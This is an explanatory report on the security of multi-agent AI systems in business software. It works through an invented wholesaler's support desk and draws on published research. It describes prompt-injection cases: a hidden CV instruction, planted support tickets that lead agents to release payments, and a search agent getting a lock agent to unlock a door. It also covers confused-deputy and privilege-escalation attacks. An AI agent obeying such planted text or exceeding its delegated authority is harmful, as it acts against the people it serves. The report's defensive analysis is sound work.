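# Security of Multi-Agent Orchestration in Enterprise Software

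## How AI agents share work in business software

In multi-agent orchestration, several AI programs divide a job among themselves. Companies use it for office work that crosses several systems. For example, settling a customer complaint can mean reading a support ticket, correcting a record, sending an email and paying a refund, and a different program may handle each step. Securing such a system mostly means deciding what each program may do, on whose behalf, and where its actions are checked.

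Engineers working on shared computers in the 1970s developed much of the security theory. Language models add a new difficulty because they cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from text that merely looks like one.

### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the program can run, such as a database query or a call that sends an email. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop.

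The program starts the loop by giving the model a goal and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the job is done or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the model only proposes an action and other software executes it. A company can therefore put a check between the proposal and its execution. A component outside the model that allows or refuses each action is called a policy enforcement point.

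An orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to carry it out. The authority is what matters for security, because a sub-agent without any could read its instructions but not act on them. In the design Anthropic recommends for complex work, the orchestrator's model determines the sub-tasks after receiving the request, so nobody can list them beforehand. Some systems also create new sub-agents as they run, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together.

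### One request, from the user to the database

Take an invented firm, a wholesaler of kitchen equipment, whose support desk runs on an orchestrator and four sub-agents.

| Agent | Permissions | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0 | Nothing directly; it assigns work to the others |
| Ticket reader | 2 | Read support tickets; read their attachments |
| Records editor | 6 | Read, create and change customer records; read, create and change orders |
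| Mail sender | 2 | Look up email addresses; send email |
| Invoice payer | 3 | Read invoices; approve payments; release payments |

All the permissions are distinct, which makes 13 in total.

A customer writes in with a new delivery address, and the firm's software saves the message as a ticket. The next morning, a support manager tells the orchestrator to deal with the ticket and let the customer know. The orchestrator's model breaks the task into three jobs. It assigns the first to the ticket reader, which fetches the ticket and returns a summary. The orchestrator then sends the records editor the customer's number and new address. The records editor's model writes an update, and the software around the model attaches a credential (a piece of data that proves identity or permission) and sends both to the customer database. The database software confirms that the credential covers changes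 to customer records and stores the new address. Finally, the mail sender writes to the customer.

By the time the request reaches the database, several models have reworded it. The database receives the records editor's valid credential, but no information about the manager who asked for the change or the customer whose message supplied the address. Surapani and colleagues regard this loss as the typical weakness of long chains, because each hand-over can compress or drop context until an action arrives with a valid identity but no link to what a person approved.

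Although the table shows zero permissions for the orchestrator, its reach includes all 13 if the sub-agents simply do what it asks. An agent's reach, which security teams often call its blast radius, is everything it could read, change or trigger, directly or through other agents, if it were hijacked.

### Fixed workflows, agent discovery and the protocols

The wholesaler could have built its support desk as a fixed workflow, in which a developer writes ordinary code that runs the ticket reader, then the records editor, then the mail sender. The models still do the reading and writing, but they do not choose which agent runs next. The invoice payer is not in the sequence, so nothing a customer writes in a ticket about an address can trigger it.

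Agent discovery removes the fixed sequence by letting agents find and call one another as needed. It usually matches a task against descriptions of what each agent can do. ServiceNow's Now Assist, a business product that the security company AppOmni examined in 2025, has this feature. Nobody has to foresee every combination of steps, but the company will not have reviewed the combinations it did not foresee. For example, an address change might now reach the agent that pays invoices. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest design that works. It favours workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and reserves self-directing agents for problems whose steps nobody can set out in advance.

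These systems rely on two kinds of standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the problem it addressed: a model without tools lists the steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and create the ticket by hand. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which calls the protocol the industry standard. Anthropic has an interest in describing its own protocol that way, but the download figure makes the description plausible.

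The best-known protocol for connecting one agent to another is Agent-to-Agent (A2A). Its first full version became final in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts shared agent software. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a small file with the agent's identity, abilities and address, and the method a caller must use to prove its own identity. Agents then send each other work as a "Task" with its own identification number. At the wholesaler, the records editor might reach the customer database through MCP, while the orchestrator might use A2A to ask a courier company's agent for a delivery date.

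### Identity, permission and credentials

An Agent Card can specify how a caller must prove its identity, but a caller that does so may still not be allowed to do what it requests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize is to grant access. The wholesaler's database authenticates the records editor by confirming that an update really comes from it, and authorizes the update by confirming that the records editor may change that customer's address.

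Granting permissions one at a time is tedious, so administrators bundle them into roles and assign the role to a person or program. In cloud computing, an agent's execution role is the set of permissions it runs with. Roles are rather coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, which is the same on every request but covers actions that ought to depend on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

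Programs mostly prove their identity with secret keys or tokens. Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, so a service that receives one cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal such secrets when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them carelessly.

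Delegation makes this worse if every agent in the chain uses the same credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses as its baseline a system that gives its first agent one broad bearer credential and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote the paper, present this as common practice. Both work for a company that sells a product to address the problem, and they built the baseline themselves, so their test is better evidence of what such a design permits than of how many firms use it. The alternative, which the technical literature calls attenuation, is for each agent to delegate less authority than it holds. The orchestrator would give the records editor authority over only one customer's record for one job, and several token standards can express such limits.

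### Prompt injection

Narrowing matters partly because agents cannot be relied on to follow only their owners' instructions, a weakness that comes from how language models work. Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. He has no access to the system and only writes text that it will later read.

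Web developers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and a badly written website passes them to the database, which runs them. The well-understood fix is to send the command and the user's data to the database separately. The database engine treats the two as different kinds of input, so it can never interpret the data as a command.

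A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's rules, the manager's request and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the token likely to come next. A label such as "the following is only data" is also part of that sequence, so it may influence the prediction but can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the text that follows.

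Developers can partly defend against attacks by training models to give priority to instructions from the right source, marking outside text more clearly, or running detectors that look for attacks. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Surapani and colleagues similarly conclude that training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions but cannot guarantee that a model won't propose one. David C argues that no product can remove the risk entirely, and that companies have to manage what remains through how they design, build and run their systems. He advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

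Prompt injection in business software is often second-order, meaning that an attacker stores an instruction in a record and it takes effect later, when an agent working for someone else reads it. At the wholesaler, anybody can file a ticket, so a stranger could file one containing an instruction aimed at whichever agent opens it. When the support manager asks the orchestrator to clear the queue the next day, the ticket reader includes the instruction in its summary, and an agent with far more authority than the stranger acts on it. If this lets the stranger read a record or obtain a payment that he could not have got by asking, the result is privilege escalation, which means gaining or using permissions beyond those that a user or task should have.

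### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for computers shared by many people, because nobody then knew how to build a large system without flaws. Two of them apply directly to agents. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps it all day relies on an earlier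 check in the same way.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named a failure that neither principle quite describes, in which a program has the right to act but does so for the wrong person. Hardy illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the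 write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had legitimate reasons to write there. A built-in list of sensitive files would have needed revision whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff granted the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

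An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but with more parties involved. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate. Both cases are illustrations, not reported incidents, but the designs described above allow every step.

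Hardy's remedy, the use of capabilities, only partly carries over to language models. His compiler was ordinary code, so a programmer could make it present the right capability for each file. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no programmer can fix in advance which text the model will act on. Capabilities can still limit what a confused agent can access if they are narrow. Surapani and colleagues observe that a capability covering the whole email system grants too much. If the wholesaler's records editor held a capability for a single customer's record, a hijacked model could not use it to open other customers' records, but it could still write a false address into that one.

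## How widely agents are deployed, and how to list a company's own

A company can only limit the authority of agents it knows it has, so securing a multi-agent system starts with listing its agents. Published adoption figures give some idea of how long that list might be, but most come from companies that sell agents or related services, and hardly any measure whether one agent can call another.

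### Platforms that run several agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Thirteen are business platforms, including ServiceNow, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and Google's Gemini Enterprise. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, but only six support A2A, all of them business platforms.

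Salesforce put Agentforce on sale in October 2024, and some customers now use another of its products, MuleSoft Agent Fabric, to coordinate Agentforce with other agents. The AI Agent Index dates ServiceNow's *AI Agents* product to March 2025. That same month, Amazon added multi-agent collaboration to Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. Google published a development kit for multi-agent systems in April, and Microsoft announced multi-agent orchestration for Copilot Studio in May. In October, Amazon released Bedrock AgentCore, which hosts agents that customers write themselves.

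There may be no single switch that an administrator can use to turn orchestration on. A ServiceNow customer deploys a prebuilt agent or describes a new one in plain language, then sets who can discover or call it and which data it can use. In Copilot Studio, whoever builds an agent can attach another agent to it. Developers using Bedrock's collaboration feature name a supervisor agent and its collaborators, while customers using AgentCore or Google's kit connect agents in their own code. The person who connects two agents is therefore often a developer or an office worker, and the central IT department might never hear of it. The products also keep changing. Kelly (2026) reports in *Trust and security top of mind* that Amazon's cloud chief announced changes across the company's range on 1 December 2026.

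### How many firms run agents

The best official figures cover AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a nationally representative government survey in which 18% of American firms reported using AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Since agents are one kind of AI, the share of firms knowingly running them in a business function that winter was probably well below 18%.

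Commercial surveys report much higher numbers, mostly for much larger companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion in the consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The results depend heavily on the question's wording. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey runs the survey itself and sells advice on adopting AI.

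The highest figure comes from Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, in which 83% of organisations reported that most or all of their teams had adopted agents. Salesforce and the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in nine countries, in October and November 2025. The definition of an agent was broad enough to include tools that schedule meetings and send follow-ups. Salesforce sells agents and software for connecting them, so it has little reason to prefer a narrow definition.

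At the other end, Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 19% of organisations have deployed agents, "mostly to a limited extent". Databricks, a data platform company, apparently took that number from an MIT Technology Review survey, not from its own customer data. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) gives 19% as the share that had deployed agents at scale, which is nearly the opposite.

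Estimates on this subject often vary this widely. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) cites an earlier review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work, as of mid-2024, ran from about 5% to 40%. I would not average any of these numbers. A security officer at a large company should assume that the company has agents somewhere. At a small company, the officer can't assume either way without checking.

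### How many agents call other agents

Salesforce's survey respondents reported an average of 12 agents per organisation and expected 67% more within two years, which would make about 20. The British respondents reported an average of 13. These counts cover only the agents IT managers knew about, so they leave out the ones an inventory most needs to find.

The same survey comes closest to measuring how many agents work together. Half of the agents operated in isolation, so at most half were part of a multi-agent system. That is surprisingly high compared with a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) that a third of agent deployments would combine agents with different skills by 2027. The two companies may be counting different things, and an agent in a multi-agent system can't necessarily start another agent.

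Databricks reports the most striking growth figure, a 327% increase in multi-agent workflows over four months. The figure covers active customers of its own platform, and the period starts in July 2025, when Databricks launched its product for coordinating agents. Almost any new product grows quickly from its first month. By October, that product accounted for 37% of the use of Databricks' agent-building tools. This share is more informative, but it covers only people who had already chosen those tools.

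Records of what software did are better evidence than opinion. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring service, finds that 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single service call and only 18% involved three or more. Datadog concludes that most agents are still "monolithic", meaning they run as one unit, but acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than most firms do. Several agents running inside one service could also look like a single agent in this data.

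### What became of Gartner's forecast

In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The same press release also says "up to 40%", which any lower figure would satisfy. With less than a month left in 2026, there seems to be no public count of applications that include such agents. A later Gartner survey found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach, but that figure measures organisations rather than applications and covers every kind of AI.

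Salesforce's figures allow a rough check on the forecast's starting point, Gartner's "less than 5%" for 2025. Salesforce's respondents had an average of 957 applications and 12 agents, so even if each agent were in a different application, only about 1.3% of the applications would contain one in use. That is consistent with Gartner's figure, but it can't show whether the forecast is right, partly because the survey took place a year before the deadline and partly because a vendor may ship an agent that the customer never uses. For security purposes, an unused agent still belongs on the company's list if an employee can turn it on.

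### Working systems are simpler than the marketing

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about the agents they build. They did this between April and November 2025, then kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built fixed workflows. In one, an agent helps with insurance approvals by always checking coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sealed-off environment with strict automated checks.

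The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 systems with an answer to the question, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a human stepped in. Of 67 systems, 92.5% mainly served people. About five mainly served other software, and those may not all have served other agents. Developers told interviewers that they deliberately limited autonomy to keep the systems reliable. Security was a lower priority, and they mostly relied on design choices such as read-only access to provide it. Yet 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

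Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as estimates for all firms. They recruited many participants through professional contacts and conferences, and their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP. The data are also a year old, and McKinsey's survey suggests that large companies' use of agents has advanced since then. However, funders that sell agents seem unlikely to bias a study towards finding that agents are simple.

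There are practical reasons to use a single agent. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared one agent with a multi-agent design for explaining why industrial tests had failed. The single agent was about three times faster and cost about half as much. Practitioners preferred its report in one scenario and the multi-agent report in the other. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the plan. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent did slightly better on ServiceNow tasks, completing 73.6% of them. The pair scored 6.8 percentage points higher on ERPNext, a business management system where many tasks involve records that depend on one another. Overall, the single agent was cheaper, and the pair's advantage was greater with weaker models.

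Neither experiment measured security, but both are relevant to it because if one agent does the job as well, a company can avoid the second agent, its credential and the connection between them. I think the production evidence shows that large networks of agents calling one another freely were still unusual in late 2025. That is reassuring about the average system, but we can infer little from it about the few that do work this way, or about connections that a platform allows but nobody has used yet.

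### What vendors disclose about safety

A buyer may not be able to learn about such connections, or the safeguards around them, from the vendor's public documents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information, including eight on safety, for each of the 30 products in their Index. They used only public material and did not test the products. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The business platforms had the largest share of gaps, with 69 of their 104 safety entries empty.

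Internal safety results were missing for 25 of the 30 products, and information on outside testing was missing for 23. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and none of them was a business platform. Business vendors mostly wrote about compliance certificates and data security. Those certificates are worth having, but they do not show how often a planted instruction gets through. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but described no way to isolate the agent.

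ServiceNow's entry in the Index, for example, lists a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, settings for user and data access, and AppOmni's research on agent discovery. The entry is "None found" for isolation, types of risk evaluated, internal safety results and outside testing. The researchers used that phrase when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent, so ServiceNow may well have run tests it has not published. They gave all 30 companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The Index also has flaws, such as an answer on how to stop a ServiceNow agent in an emergency that only repeats the answer on monitoring.

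A customer can ask the vendor for missing information, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and should write down which questions went unanswered. On a platform where customers design their own agents, only the customer knows which records an agent reads and who else can edit them, so the vendor cannot supply those facts.

### Taking the inventory

The inventory needs six facts about each agent.

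1. Its owner, meaning a named person who can change it or switch it off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a system in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions as a separate case from those that cross organisational boundaries. If an outside company runs the agent, record that company as well as the employee responsible for the connection.
2. The identity it runs under. This is an account or execution role, and its name may differ from the agent's display name. Some agents borrow the account of whoever starts them, and the list should note that.
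3. Its tools, with a note of whether each can only read or can also change, send or pay.
4. The data it reads, including attachments, replies from other agents and any memory it keeps between conversations.
5. Everyone who can write to that data. People tend to skip this one, but second-order prompt injection depends on it.
6. The agents it can call. Take this from the configuration, since a diagram shows only what the designer had in mind.

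For the kitchen wholesaler's support desk, with agent discovery turned off, the result might look like this.

| Agent | Owner | Identity | Tools | Data it reads | Who can write to that data | Agents it can call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Support manager | Account support-01 | None of its own | Staff requests; replies from sub-agents | Support staff; indirectly, anyone a sub-agent quotes | All four sub-agents |
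| Ticket reader | Support manager | Account support-02 | Read tickets and attachments | Tickets and attachments | Anyone who files a ticket | None |
| Records editor | Sales manager | Account support-03 | Read, create and change customer records and orders | Customer records; orders | Sales staff; customers, through the web shop; the agent itself | None |
| Mail sender | Support manager | Account support-04 | Look up addresses; send email | Email addresses | Sales staff; customers, through the web shop | None |
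| Invoice payer | Finance manager | Account finance-01 | Read invoices; approve and release payments | Invoices | Finance staff; suppliers | None |

Every sub-agent also reads the orchestrator's instructions, which the table omits to save space. These instructions can carry text from a stranger's support ticket to the invoice payer. No single row shows that route, and the finance manager, who owns the invoice payer, might not realize that support tickets can influence it. Turning on agent discovery could change the last column in every row, but no other column.

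To fill in such a table, the wholesaler would first export the list of agents from each platform it uses, of which there may be several. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports research by the news site VentureBeat in which the median enterprise ran three orchestration platforms at once. The wholesaler would then compare the exported lists with its accounts and credentials, since an account that no listed agent or person uses may belong to an unlisted agent. For each agent, it would follow the last column, add any agent not yet on the list, and continue until no new names turn up. The list needs a date, and the wholesaler has to repeat the exercise when a platform, tool or permission changes.

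### Agents that the list misses

Platform exports miss agents that staff build elsewhere. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Amazon's cloud business based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still applied approval procedures designed for six-month IT projects to work that takes days. Some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. One executive said that "shadow AI", which staff use without the IT department's approval, was ten times the scale of the unapproved software of earlier years. That is one person's impression, reported by a company that sells services for managing agents, but the Census Bureau data support the general point. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function,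 and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* confirms that workers sometimes use AI that their firm has not formally adopted.

Suppose a sales clerk at the wholesaler builds an agent that reads the shared inbox and updates a spreadsheet of orders. The agent runs under her account, so it has no separate entry in the account list. Punishing her would discourage her colleagues from reporting their own agents. The company would probably find more agents by offering a short registration form and promising quick approval than by imposing a ban.

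Companies also overlook agents in purchased software because nobody there decided to build them. In the Salesforce survey, 36% of agents were prebuilt online products, 34% came embedded in business platforms, and companies had built the other 30% themselves. An embedded agent can arrive in a routine update to a product that had no agent when the company approved it years ago. Purchasing staff can ask each supplier whether its product contains an agent, but the label is unreliable. Gartner complains of "agentwashing", the habit of calling a simple assistant an agent, and a supplier might as easily call a real agent an assistant. A better question is whether a language model in the product can choose an action and carry it out.

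Network logs are only partly useful for finding agents. According to the AI Agent Index, ServiceNow's software identifies itself to other websites as "ServiceNow/1.0" whether or not an agent made the request, so a company cannot use web traffic logs to tell which requests came from agents. For software written in-house, a company can check which code libraries each service depends on, as Datadog did to find agent frameworks. By early 2026, nearly 18% of organisations in Datadog's data used a framework, about twice the share a year earlier. This check alone would miss many agents, because 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written theirs without a framework and called the model provider directly. Searching the code for those calls and comparing the model providers' bills with the company's list of agents should find most of the rest.

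## Writing the threat model

While an inventory shows what each agent can do, a threat model is a short document that sets out who might attack the system, what they could control, and what must stay true even if they get in. Many companies seem to have deployed agents without one. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, report this gap at every security team they talk to, though they also promote a method for filling it.

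### Assume that an attacker controls the model

Whoever writes a threat model has to decide how far to trust the language model inside each agent. Dantuluri and Sundi do not trust it at all, and assume that an attacker may control the entire output of any agent's model. The attacker can also watch and replay network traffic, and steal a credential from a compromised agent or tool. They assume that the attacker can't break cryptography, that the software that issues credentials and checks actions works correctly, and that each running program can reliably prove which program it is.

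This way, the wholesaler can use the inventory to work out what a stranger could do with the ticket reader's account. It doesn't have to predict whether the ticket reader will fall for a planted instruction, which nobody there can do.

Assuming that an attacker controls the model also helps designers find weaknesses before anything is built. In *Securing the Swarm*, Gentyala (2026), a consultant at the IT services company HCLTech, proposes a risk score for each action, which multiplies the cost of the targeted resource by one minus the agent's confidence in the task. Actions with a high score need a person's approval. But an attacker who controls the model can presumably also set its confidence to 1, which makes the risk 0 whatever the resource's cost. Gentyala also proposes that a person approve every external transfer of money. That rule still works under this assumption because it does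 not depend on the model.

### Four adversaries and five goals

Dantuluri and Sundi name four adversaries, although these are ways of attacking more than kinds of people.

- **Confused deputy.** Planted text manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker. At the wholesaler, a stranger's ticket might lead the invoice payer to release a payment.
- **Token theft and replay.** The attacker copies a bearer credential from an agent or tool and uses it from somewhere else.
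- **Privilege escalation through prompt injection.** Planted text causes an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need. The records editor, sent to correct one address, might start changing orders.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** The attacker takes over a sub-agent, or one of its tools, that holds more authority than its task requires.

A single malicious ticket could involve three of these at once. Listing them separately is still useful because a control that stops one may not stop another. For example, tying a credential to one machine prevents a thief from using it elsewhere, but doesn't prevent a confused deputy attack.

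The five goals are the statements that must stay true. Each needs a concrete, testable version. The wholesaler's versions might read as follows.

1. A hijacked agent cannot use authority beyond what somebody explicitly delegated to it. During an address change, the records editor can alter one customer's record and no others.
2. Each hand-over can only narrow authority. The orchestrator cannot give a sub-agent any permission that the manager's request did not cover.
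3. A stolen credential does not work outside the program that received it. The mail sender's token fails on any other machine.
4. The company can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority. The finance manager can stop the invoice payer within five minutes, including at weekends.
5. Every privileged action traces back to a chain of delegation. For any changed address, the log identifies the manager who asked and every agent in between.

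Dantuluri and Sundi's paper presents LLM Shield, their employer's product, as meeting the requirements they derive from these goals. Most of the goals restate principles from the 1970s and 1980s, so this connection does not make them wrong, but it may help explain what they leave out. All five concern authority and credentials, which such a product manages, rather than whether an authorized action is the right one. A hijacked records editor with authority over one customer's record could write a thief's address into it without violating any of the goals. The wholesaler therefore needs some goals of its own, such as "no order ships to a new address until the customer has confirmed it by telephone".

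### When an action counts as privilege escalation

A stricter definition would cover the thief's address. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from a user's request, $q$, and the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, $T_q$. Privilege escalation occurs if any agent, at any point while the system handles the request, generates an action outside that set:

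$$\exists\, S_i,\ a,\ \tau_a \in T_a : \tau_a \notin T_q$$

Here $S_i$ is a state of the system during the request, $a$ is an agent, and $T_a$ is the set of actions that the agent generates in that state. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents. Each action includes its details, so updating the right record with the wrong address is escalation, even though the agent has permission to update the record. If the ticket reader asks another agent for a payment, that message is escalation even before any money moves.

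Nobody has a list of $T_q$ in advance. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined" and acknowledge that this makes defence hard. Their definition works best in a test, where the tester knows which actions the task needs. Dantuluri and Sundi's definition relies on a written grant, which software can enforce but which may be too broad. A company could use the written grant for its controls and the stricter definition to judge how well those controls work. The stricter definition is likely to raise some false alarms, because it counts even a harmless extra look-up as escalation.

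Ji and colleagues consider a milder attacker than Dantuluri and Sundi do. He can plant text and supply untrustworthy agents, but he can't directly alter what a running agent does. They also assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents misbehave only when hostile input prompts them to. Going through every kind of input and action in their formal model, they find five routes for an attack:

- the user's own request;
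- the result of a tool call;
- a document store that the agent searches;
- a message from another agent;
- the actions of an unverified agent from a third party.

Attacks through other agents' messages and through third-party agents are possible only in multi-agent systems, and the researchers combined the two in a smart-home demonstration. A user installs a web search agent whose hidden standing instructions tell it to have the front door unlocked. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it sends a message to the other agents, and the trusted agent that controls the lock opens the door. A benign search agent produced the same result when the instruction came from retrieved web content. The fault was that the lock agent accepted another agent's request as though the user had made it. Broadcasting messages was not the cause, since the researchers also demonstrated the attack on a system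 whose agents message each other individually. The remedy is to check where a request came from before acting on it, which the researchers' defence does by recording the path between agents.

These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed. They apply easily to the wholesaler, where the ticket reader corresponds to the search agent and the invoice payer corresponds to the lock.

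### Who holds authority, and where a limit disappears

A company needs to know who could have made a request before it can check where the request came from. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers of "principals", meaning anyone or anything whose identity, authority or accountability matters when an agent uses a tool.

| Layer | Principal | At the wholesaler | What could go wrong there |
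|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Support manager | Gives an instruction beyond his own authority |
| 1 | Operator, which configures the agents | The wholesaler itself | An insider issues a credential that is too broad |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Turns planted text into a job for another agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Ticket reader, records editor, mail sender, invoice payer | A compromised one steers the orchestrator off its task |
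| 4 | Tools and data | Ticket system, databases, payment service | A stranger's text enters through a record |

Legitimate authority starts with the human user and should shrink with each delegation, but text can travel in any direction. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend drawing two diagrams, one showing who gave authority to whom and one showing where content comes from and where it can go. The ticket system appears in both because the ticket reader needs permission to open it and it contains text written by strangers. Before an action goes ahead, a check should confirm that the agent has the authority to take it and that the content behind the action is allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

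In their invoice example, a request to summarize an inbox ends in a payment. The planted text enters at Layer 4, and the orchestrator at Layer 2 turns it into a job for Layer 3, although the user at Layer 0 authorized only reading. That limit existed only in the wording of the user's request, not in any credential, so once the orchestrator left those words out, no later component could recover them. Even a finance sub-agent immune to planted text in emails might have paid, because it received an ordinary-looking job from its own orchestrator.

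A threat model should therefore have one line for each hand-over in the inventory, stating the limit that should be passed on with the task and how it is passed on. For the hand-over from the wholesaler's orchestrator to its records editor, the limit is "this customer, address only". If that limit is stated only in the wording of the message, a hijacked model can drop it, and the hand-over should go on the list of things to fix.

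### What OWASP and MAESTRO catch

Few companies will write all of this from nothing, and two published frameworks are common starting points. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its list of web security flaws, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. Its entries are:

1. agent goal hijack;
2. tool misuse;
3. identity and privilege abuse;
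4. supply chain vulnerabilities;
5. unexpected code execution;
6. memory and context poisoning;
7. insecure communication between agents;
8. cascading failures;
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents;
10. rogue agents.

Delegation comes up mostly under identity and privilege abuse. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful credential for a company's code repositories. During a hand-over, the credential leaks to an orchestration agent with fewer privileges. An outsider's request then gets that agent to publish or delete a private repository. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of this entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes the central problems as authority that agents inherit without limits and confused deputies that span several agents.

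The entry on communication between agents covers forged, altered or replayed messages, such as when an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description. Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, one security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and the agents downstream of it shut down parts of the network. SC Media reports that OWASP warns of compromises spreading faster than people can reason about them.

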